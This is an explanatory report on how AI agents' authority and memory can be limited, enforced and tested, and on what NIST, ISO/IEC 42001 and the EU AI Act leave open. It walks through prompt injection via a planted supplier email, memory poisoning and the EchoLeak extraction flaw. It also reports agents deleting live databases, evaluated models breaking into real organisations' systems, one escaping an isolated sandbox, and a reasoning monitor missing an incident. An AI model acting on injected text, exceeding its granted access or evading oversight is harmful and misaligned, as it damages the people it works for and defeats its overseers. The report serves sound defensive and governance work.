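# What general AI risk standards leave open about agent authority and memory, and how those limits are enforced and tested

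## What do agent authority, memory isolation and least agency mean?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, with limited human supervision. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent can send an email or place an order itself. An organisation that runs an agent has to define the agent's authority, meaning which actions it can take, on which resources, for whom and under what conditions. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, the organisation also has to decide when notes made for one user may be used for another. Memory isolation means preventing what an agent stores for one user, task or organisation from reaching or influencing another without permission.

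General AI risk standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, describe how an organisation should manage AI risk. Neither contains a rule on which actions a particular agent may take or whose memories it may mix. Most of the concepts engineers apply to those questions come from work in the 1970s and 1980s on computers shared by many people.

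### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that work for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The model reads its context, which is the text in front of it: its instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and whatever came back from earlier steps.
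2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "search the catalogue for nitrile gloves, size M".
3. Software outside the model, which engineers call the host or runtime, executes the call.
4. The result goes into the context, and the model reads it before it chooses the next step.

The model only produces text, and the host turns that text into an effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or retrieve something, so a harmless-looking search counts as well as a payment. The paper also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

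Credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems) belong with the host, at step 3. The model requests an order, and the host signs in to the ordering system and places it. The person who wanted the action, the model that chose it, the host that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can therefore be four different parties, and the service may see only the credential. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warns that in practice credentials also turn up in the context, memory or tool output, and pass from there to tasks and agents that were not meant to have them.

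The host loads notes from memory into the context at step 1 and saves new notes to memory after step 4. The model reads the loaded notes alongside everything else in the context.

An enforcement point can check an action between steps 2 and 3. It is software outside the model that allows or refuses the action before it takes effect.

### A purchasing agent with two buyers

In an invented company, two buyers, Ana and Ben, share one purchasing agent. Ana buys laboratory supplies and may order up to €5,000 at a time. Ben buys office furniture and may order up to €1,000. The agent has four tools, which let it search supplier catalogues, use the purchasing department's email, open contract records and place orders. It also stores notes about both buyers. Ana's notes include an unpublished 12% discount from a glassware supplier, and Ben's include his preference for no comparison quotes, because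 he always uses the same furniture dealer. The host signs in to every system with a single service account, which can read all the contracts and place orders of any size.

Cyber agencies worry that an attacker could take over an AI agent's access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

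Security engineers call each party in such a system a principal, meaning a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority someone can represent, limit and audit. Ana, Ben, the company, the agent and the ordering service are all principals. Surapani and colleagues arrange principals in layers, with the human user at the top as the source of legitimate authority and the company, as operator, just below. Authority at different layers can conflict. For example, Ben may ask for something that company policy forbids, or the company may have given the agent a tool that Ben has no right to use. When Ana asks the agent to reorder gloves, she delegates to it, meaning she gives it some of her authority for that purpose.

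### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The oldest rule for limiting authority comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey of how shared computers protect users' information from one another. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They were concerned more with accidents and errors than with attacks. A program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong, and if a privilege is misused, there are fewer programs to audit. If Ana asks the purchasing agent what gloves cost, the agent only needs to search the catalogue. If it can also place orders, it could buy gloves by mistake when the model misreads her question.

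The rule is harder to apply to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues compare them with phone apps. An app's developer writes a fixed program for a fixed purpose, so a reviewer can compare its list of permissions with its code. An agent has no fixed program, and nobody knows what it needs until the user states the task. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent's privileges should change again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this adjustment in its definition, under which an agent should have the minimum it needs for its current task and that minimum should change with the task. How narrowly to set the minimum is a separate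 design question.

Letting the model choose how much privilege to use does not work well. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents picked a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Even a carefully limited agent can misuse its permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named one fault that causes this, and illustrated it with a story Hardy calls "nearly true". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates other programs) with permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler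 had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Every part had followed its rules. The problem, Hardy wrote, was that "the compiler serves two masters and carries some authority from each", with no way to express which authority it meant to use. He thought the obvious fixes were poor. If the compiler checked for the billing file's name, someone would have to extend the check to every other sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it.

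The purchasing agent is a deputy of the same kind. Suppose Ben, who has no right to see laboratory contracts, asks it whether his furniture dealer's payment terms are worse than the glassware supplier's. The records system lets the agent open the glassware contract because the agent's account has permission to read it, and Ben gets his comparison, perhaps without meaning any harm. Trimming the agent's permissions would not fix this, since the agent has to read that contract when Ana asks. The system needs to link each request to the person who made it. Surapani and colleagues therefore require that the right principal has authorised the particular action, within the scope of the task, in addition to the agent holding a credential.

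### Prompt injection

A stranger can exploit the same weakness by email. Suppose Ana asks the agent to summarise this week's quotes. One supplier's email contains a price list, followed by a line telling purchasing assistants to order 400 units today and skip confirmation because the buyer has already agreed. At step 4 of the loop, that line enters the context alongside Ana's request. If the model treats it as an instruction, its next tool call places the order. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in an email, web page, document or tool result as an instruction.

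Surapani and colleagues class this attack as a variant of the confused deputy. The supplier has no authority to order anything at the company, so it uses Ana's. Inboxes are awkward because the agent is allowed to read them and any outsider can write to them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the rule that the attack breaks: "Context informs; grants authorize." The agent can use the email as information that gloves cost €9 a box, but not as permission to buy them.

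Ignoring every instruction it came across would protect an agent from this, but would also make it much less useful. If a supplier writes that a product has been discontinued and names the replacement, Ana probably wants the agent to look up the replacement. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is also outside text, and it is supposed to change what an agent does. They separate acceptable from unacceptable influence by where the text came from and how large a change it causes, and concede that current agents are poor at tracking where text came from.

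They also doubt that training can remove the problem. A model trained never to do something refrains only with some probability, which depends on the input. A check that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests lets 1% through, and an attacker can search for those. That is the main argument for putting the enforcement point outside the model, where a rule such as "no order above €5,000 for Ana" gives the same result however persuasive the email was.

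### From least privilege to least agency

OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, uses the term excessive agency for the condition that lets a model's bad output turn into a damaging action. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* treats the reason for the bad output as secondary. It may be prompt injection, or the model may simply have made something up. The guidance traces the condition to three root causes, and the purchasing agent can have all of them:

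- **Excessive functionality.** The company wanted the agent to read quotes and answer suppliers. The email tool it installed can also delete messages.
- **Excessive permissions.** The agent only ever needs to read contracts, but its service account can edit them too, and covers every buyer's contracts at once.
- **Excessive autonomy.** The agent places a €4,800 order for Ana without asking her to confirm it.

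Least privilege addresses the email tool and the service account, but it helps much less with the order. Ana is allowed to spend €4,800, and the agent needs the ordering tool to buy anything, so the task requires each permission. The company may still want a person to review the order before the money is spent. Least agency is a broader rule that covers this by limiting an agent to the tools, permissions and freedom to act unsupervised that its task needs.

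The phrase "least agency" comes from OWASP's separate list of risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduced the list in December 2025 and explained that the project's earlier work on excessive agency had not gone deep enough. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle as the minimum autonomy an agent requires for "safe, bounded tasks". AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead uses "agency" for what a system may do and "autonomy" for how freely it does so without a person. Under those definitions, an agent that can do a great deal but needs approval for each action has high agency and low autonomy, and "least agency" would not cover the limit on autonomy that OWASP added.

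Freedom from supervision is one reason to look past individual permissions, and the way permissions combine is another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that permissions that look harmless individually can together create a risk that a permission-by-permission review misses. The purchasing agent is allowed to read contracts and email suppliers, both for good reasons, but together these permissions let it send one supplier's prices to a competitor. The paper also describes gatekeeping, where an agent cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. An agent that could approve Ben's requests for access to contract files would have this power even if it could not read the contracts itself.

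OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* offers a practical measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Suppose the company lets the agent place orders below €1,000 without approval. The agent could place fifty €999 orders in an afternoon, so the maximum is close to €50,000 rather than €999, unless something also limits the total.

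Practitioners now consider the problem more serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) said that edition was based on expert rankings and thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, one of the project's supporters, called excessive agency the risk on which the experts and the incident record agree most clearly.

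### Kinds of memory and two aims of isolation

"Memory" covers several stores that behave differently. The context of one session holds Ana's current conversation and the results of its tool calls. Anything the host doesn't save from it is gone when she finishes. Long-term memory, which includes the discount note, is what the host saves and loads again later. Sotiropoulos lists summaries, entries in a searchable store and cached state. Shared documents, such as the company's purchasing policy, are files that people wrote for many readers, and Ana and Ben should both be able to reach them through the agent. Finally, several agents may read and write the same memory. If the company adds an invoice-checking agent that uses the purchasing agent's notes on which suppliers are reliable, a mistake in those notes affects payments as well as orders.

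Isolation in these stores has to protect both confidentiality, so that Ben cannot learn Ana's data, and integrity, so that Ben's data cannot steer Ana's agent. Confidentiality fails if Ben asks what discount he should expect on glassware and the agent, with Ana's note in its context, answers 12%. Integrity fails if the host saves Ben's preference, "skip comparison quotes", without his name and loads it when Ana asks for a centrifuge, and the agent then buys from the first supplier it finds. Neither user has seen the other's data, so a test that looked only for leaks would pass this system even though Ben's note has cost Ana's department money.

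An outsider can use the same route. If the host had saved the supplier's planted line about skipping confirmation as a note, it could have affected orders weeks later, even with the email closed. AWS describes this as memory poisoning, in which false information corrupts decisions across many interactions and users.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered both aims. They defined complete isolation as a separation into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible", and advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users share, since each is a possible path between them. They also noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, as Ben is. Complete isolation would be too strict for this company because it would cut both buyers off from the purchasing policy and stop Ana from handing her supplier notes to Ben when she goes on leave. The definition of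 memory isolation therefore includes the words "without permission", and the company needs rules about who can permit sharing.

### What an assurance gap is

Suppose the company's AI policy contains the sentence "The purchasing agent shall respect the confidentiality of buyers' information." This is a reasonable objective, and Ben, as an employee, would know roughly how to follow it. But it does not restrict the agent until someone turns it into a control, a technical or organisational measure that serves the objective. One control would be a memory store that returns only the notes of the signed-in buyer, with the host supplying the buyer's identity so that the model cannot choose it. A tester could then put a distinctive false discount in Ana's notes, ask about it from Ben's account in many different wordings, and search both the replies and the retrieved text for the figure. The dated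 results, the version of the agent and the store's access logs would be assurance evidence, meaning records and test results that show a control exists, ran and worked.

An organisation has an assurance gap when it states an objective but derives no limit, test or evidence from it. The agent may comply with the policy sentence, but nobody can tell. Evidence also has limits. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving it would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every threat. Even if a hundred attempts from Ben's account fail, one with different wording could succeed. But the company can examine those attempts and repeat them after each change to the agent, which it cannot do with the policy sentence alone.

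## What has gone wrong when agents had too much access or shared data?

Ana and Ben's company is imaginary, but since 2025 real companies have described agents that deleted live data, broke into outside systems, or could have shown one customer's information to another. Many of these accounts come from the company at fault or from an angry customer, so some details are one-sided. The accounts are more reliable about what the agent could access, which is usually enough to work out which limit was missing.

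### A database deleted during a code freeze

Replit's coding agent builds and changes apps from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was testing it on an app with real business data. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing in the live system should have changed. The agent still ran commands against the live database and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts.

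The freeze was only text that the model read. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters, but none of them removed the agent's access. SaaStr's biggest complaint was that the agent could reach live data during development. The development version and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin's team had never suspected.

Two databases with separate credentials would have prevented the loss, because the same commands would have emptied only a test copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of the databases, a better way to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's documentation, a published app now gets its own live database. Replit could also have enforced the freeze by withdrawing the agent's permission to write until Lemkin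 lifted the freeze.

Lemkin recovered his data manually after the agent wrongly told him that restoring an earlier version would not work. That error is a reason to be careful with the agent's most quoted statement, that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model produces such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it can be as wrong as the advice about recovery. Nobody has established why the model issued the commands, though it is clear enough why they worked.

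### A token for web domains that could delete a database

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted his company's live database on Friday, April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a mismatch between credentials. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletion. The agent used it to delete the volume, which held live data, in nine seconds.

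The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He published his account while the newer data was still missing. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered all of it, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the company's side.

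Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists only restrict where a token works, such as a single workspace, project or environment. Crane also wanted to restrict what a token does, so that one made for managing domains could not delete storage. If his domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

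Railway also lacked a way to undo the deletion. Its dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the interface that programs use removed them immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the same delay to that interface, to protect customers from "a runaway script or an overeager agent". A delay would not have stopped the agent, but it would have allowed a quick recovery instead of a lost weekend. As the mention of scripts suggests, this was an ordinary gap in a hosting service, and a badly written program without AI could have caused the same loss.

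PocketOS also had written rules. The agent's instructions, as it later quoted them, forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing," and argued that the limits belong in the token system and the hosting interface. Similar reports have kept appearing, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about a coding agent that allegedly erased a developer's work.

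### An email that could draw out company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software that summarises messages and answers questions, using the emails and files that the employee using it can open. It could not send an email on its own, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could still get confidential data out of it by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything, because the attack only required Copilot to pick up the email while answering an ordinary question.

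In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the flaw the first known case in which prompt injection could extract data from an AI system in commercial use. Aim Security reported it privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer, but the possible damage was considerable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports two official severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

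Copilot's permissions already matched the employee's, so a check on whether the employee may open a given file would have passed. The weakness came from combining two things: Copilot read an outsider's text and internal files in the same context, and its answer could carry data out of the company. Microsoft had placed filters on both the incoming text and the outgoing data, but the researchers got past them.

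Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating outside senders' text from internal documents. They acknowledge that Copilot may then overlook something relevant. This would be a serious drawback for the purchasing agent, because comparing a supplier's email with an internal contract is much of its job. Its company might do better to restrict where the agent can send data, which gets in Ana's way less often. However, Microsoft's restriction of this kind had a gap.

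A related flaw affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and a fix followed in August, again with no known victims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the data would have left from the provider's servers rather than the user's browser, so the user's employer might have found no trace of the leak in its own logs.

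### Asana's connector

Both email flaws needed an attacker, but at Asana, a project-management software company, a bug alone could expose one customer's data to another. On May 1, 2025, the company released a Model Context Protocol server. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* explains that the server let products such as ChatGPT and Copilot work with a customer's Asana data. The company found the bug on June 4.

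Asana told investors in its quarterly report that "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature" had potentially made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers, and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quoted from Asana's notice to customers, saw no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana took the feature's server offline on the day it found the bug, and told customers on June 16.

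Asana lacked a working check that the data returned for each request belonged to the organisation making it. Asana did not explain in its filing whether the check was absent or faulty. Nothing suggests that a model misbehaved. An assistant that requested its user's tasks and received another organisation's would have been working normally, so training the model better would not have helped.

Agents make such a bug harder to clean up. Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that was not theirs. An agent may already have put another customer's task into a summary or a saved note, and could use it again weeks later, after Asana had repaired the server. Laboratory studies have produced leaks from agents' own memories, but in Asana's case the fault was in the connector that supplied the data.

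### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can attack computers. In one kind of test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The prompts for some of these tests told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and four models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on July 30. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added the fourth:

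- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
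- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The test environments were meant to be cut off from the internet but were not, and Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if they had been. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew about the open connection. Anthropic listed checks that could have caught it, such as validating every internet path beforehand and watching the logs in real time. Like Lemkin's freeze, the statement about internet access had no control to enforce it. It may have done more harm than saying nothing, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The prompts also never specified which systems were in scope.

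Anthropic changed its mind about the models' own conduct. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as it should. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. In September Anthropic conceded that it had drawn overly strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from that writing. The "written confession" Crane got from his coding agent should be read with similar caution as evidence of what the agent believed.

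For the second assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when there were clearer signs that the system was real, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept going in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. Anthropic identified two faults across the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it is doing harm, and recklessness in pursuing its task.

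The network boundary and the models both fell short in these four incidents. A closed network would have prevented all four however the models reasoned, while better model behavior has so far only made harm less likely. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still behaved harmfully roughly 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

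Closing accidental connections does not prevent every incident. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment that was actually isolated, and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so they needed to limit what it could do with that access.

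### Why the incidents give no failure rate

These cases don't establish how often agents fail like this. The accounts of the Replit and PocketOS deletions don't include the number of similar jobs that coding agents finish without deleting anything. Anthropic did publish totals, but the rate depends heavily on what is counted. In its July review, Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By September it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts and knew of seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of those transcripts came from models that had no open connection or were not attacking anything. The 80% figure for Mythos 5 comes from a scenario that Anthropic built to provoke the behaviour.

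None of these numbers applies to a purchasing agent, because the tested models ran without the usual safeguards and had instructions to break into something. Anthropic thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

Hindsight also makes the missing limits look more obvious than they were. PocketOS had separated testing from live data, and Microsoft had filtered what went into Copilot and what came out. Both measures were sensible, but each company still lost, or could have lost, data by another route. An account of one failure is good evidence of a particular gap, but weak evidence that closing it would have made the system safe.

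The incidents that become public are probably unusual, too. Lemkin and Crane had large, visible losses and posted about them. Aim Security was looking for flaws. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed one of the four incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Less obvious failures are even less likely to be discovered. If Ben's saved preference affected Ana's centrifuge order, the centrifuge would still arrive, and she would probably never learn she had overpaid.

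## What do general AI risk standards require, and where do they stop?

Most of the limits missing from these incidents were ordinary, such as a narrower token or a closed network connection. A company that wants to avoid similar losses will probably turn first to a recognised AI risk standard. Suppose Ana and Ben's company adopts one, but its agent still has one service account that can place orders of any size and one pool of notes about both buyers. Very little in the general standards would require the company to change the account or the notes.

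### NIST's framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a free, voluntary framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and decides who is accountable for AI risk. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system for those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them.

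Each function breaks down into briefly stated outcomes for the organisation to achieve. The eight below come closest to limiting what an agent can do or remember, but the organisation could achieve each of them without changing the agent.

| Outcome | What the company could do | What would remain true |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5: set and document risk tolerance | Record that it tolerates occasional wrong orders | The agent can place orders of any size |
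| MAP 1.6: gather system requirements and make sure staff understand them | Write that the agent shall respect buyers' confidentiality | Both buyers' notes sit in one pool |
| MAP 3.3: specify the scope of use | Write that the agent buys goods for staff | The service account can edit every contract |
| MAP 3.5: define human oversight | Have a manager read a monthly list of orders | Orders go out before anyone sees them |
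| MAP 4.2: identify internal risk controls for each component | List the password policy and the virus scanner | No software checks the agent's tool calls |
| MEASURE 2.7: evaluate security and resilience | Hire testers to attack the ordering system's login page | Nobody has tried a planted email |
| MEASURE 2.10: examine privacy risk | Find that the notes hold little personal data | Ben can get Ana's discount from the agent |
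| MANAGE 2.4: be able to switch the system off | Name an engineer who can disable the agent | A bad order takes seconds |

NIST's sample requirement for MAP 1.6 is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". This is nearly the same as the company's policy sentence about buyers' confidentiality and restricts just as little. The off switch in MANAGE 2.4 is useful against an agent that misbehaves for hours, but it would have been too slow at PocketOS.

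An organisation cannot formally fail NIST's framework, because NIST runs no certification for it and lets each organisation choose which outcomes to adopt. NIST calls the framework "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and it allows organisations to accept even high-priority risks. The full text has no clause on which tools a system may call, least privilege, or memory that lasts between sessions.

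The answers in the table are deliberately thin, and a careful team would give better ones. Under MAP 5.1, a team estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, with public incident reports named as one source. Under MEASURE 1.2, it regularly checks that existing controls work. A team that had read about PocketOS would probably look up what its own service account can do, and might then restrict it. So the framework can lead a company to the right limit. But thin and careful answers meet the same framework outcomes, so a customer who hears that the company "follows the NIST framework" cannot tell which kind it gave.

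*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which compares eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, is harsher. It argues that NIST's framework is structurally inadequate for agents because its testing suits a fixed output, whereas an agent produces a different sequence of steps each time. This goes too far, because MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring a system's behavior in live use, and NIST warns that laboratory results may differ from those in live use. A tester could apply these outcomes to the purchasing agent, but the framework leaves it to the company to state which tool calls are wrong.

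### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's profile for generative AI (AI 600-1), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is also voluntary. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from false statements to help with weapons.

The twelve risks do not include an agent exceeding its authority. The closest are information security, which includes the larger attack surface these systems create, and data privacy, which covers leaks of personal or otherwise sensitive data. Ana's discount is not personal data, but the company could reasonably call it sensitive and examine how it might leak. A €4,800 order that Ana never confirmed does not fit well under any of the twelve.

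This is partly because the profile defines generative AI as models that produce synthetic content, such as text, images and video. Most of the risks it covers concern the content itself, and few concern what the host does after the model writes a tool call. The working group behind the profile also concentrated on governance, the provenance of content, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. NIST notes that the suggested actions, which take up most of the document, mainly address those four subjects. Testing before deployment could include the agent's tool calls, but only if the company had already decided which ones to forbid.

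### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard a company can be certified against. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor checks that this system exists and that the organisation follows it.

The standard's Annex A lists 38 controls, according to public summaries, on subjects such as AI policy, impact assessment, data and system life cycles. The organisation has to explain which controls it applies and which it leaves out. The controls on responsible and intended use come closest to covering tool permissions. Under these, the company would record that the agent is for purchasing and make sure staff use it that way, which restricts Ana and Ben more than it restricts the agent. Another control covers event logs, which would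 help the company reconstruct how a bad order happened.

The controls on data come closest to covering memory. The summaries describe them as covering how an organisation acquires, checks and prepares data for developing its AI systems. The agent's notes about Ana and Ben don't fit these controls well, because the host writes them during everyday use.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. It is guidance, so a company cannot earn certification for following it.

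The company could probably earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without changing the agent, because the result depends heavily on what the company writes in its own risk assessment. It would list "agent orders the wrong goods" as a risk, rate it as low, have the head of purchasing accept it, and schedule a review for next year. An auditor would have firmer grounds to object if the assessment had called the shared notes a serious risk and nobody had acted on it.

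Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reaches a similar conclusion about these two standards, three related ISO standards and NIST's framework. None of them defines a policy language, a set of possible actions or a model of how a system carries out those actions. An organisation can therefore satisfy one of these documents "while its deployed agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls".

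ISO sells the full texts of its standards, and Koch worked from public descriptions, which Koch accepts cannot prove that something is absent. The claim that Annex A sets no limit on tool permissions or shared memory has the same weakness, so it is less certain than the equivalent claim about NIST's framework, which anyone can download and search.

### Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but these three articles apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. That class covers certain safety-related products and a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing. An agent that buys gloves and office chairs is very unlikely to qualify, but it probably would if the company also let it screen job applicants.

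Even then, the articles would reach only some of the agent's problems:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A wasted €4,800 is none of these, and neither is a leaked glassware discount.
- **Article 14** requires that people can oversee the system, override its output and stop it, to a degree that suits its risks, autonomy and context. This is the closest of the three to least agency. However, apart from a special rule for biometric identification, it does not specify which actions need a person's approval beforehand.
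- **Article 15** requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system behaves. A supplier's planted instruction plausibly counts. Ben is an authorised user, so his access to Ana's notes fits less easily.

None of the three mentions tool permissions or memory shared between users. Osmond and Jego add that the Act does not define agents. It treats them as AI systems with an intended purpose and divides responsibility between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it.

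They argue that both ideas suit agents badly. Their point about responsibility is good, because a deployer that connects a model to a live database changes what the system can do, just as the purchasing company did when it chose the four tools and the service account. Their point about purpose is weaker. They consider an agent's intermediate steps inherently unforeseeable. Nobody can predict the purchasing agent's next tool call, but the company can work out what its four tools and service account allow and set limits on that basis.

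As adopted in 2024, the Act set these articles to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company with a high-risk system should check its deadline in the current consolidated text, because many summaries still give the original dates.

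### Why the texts stop there

These documents leave permissions and memory open for good reasons. NIST intended its framework for every sector and use. Its examples range from systems that need human oversight to a model that improves video compression and may need none. A rule about ordering limits would not apply to that model. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise has to work for a company whose only AI is a camera that sorts fruit.

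A general standard also cannot set the right level of risk for every organisation. NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance because the right level depends on the context. A €5,000 limit may suit Ana's laboratory supplies but would be far too low for an airline buying fuel. In Koch's worked example, a procurement agent needs human approval above €5,000, and Koch points out that neither ISO nor NIST implies that figure.

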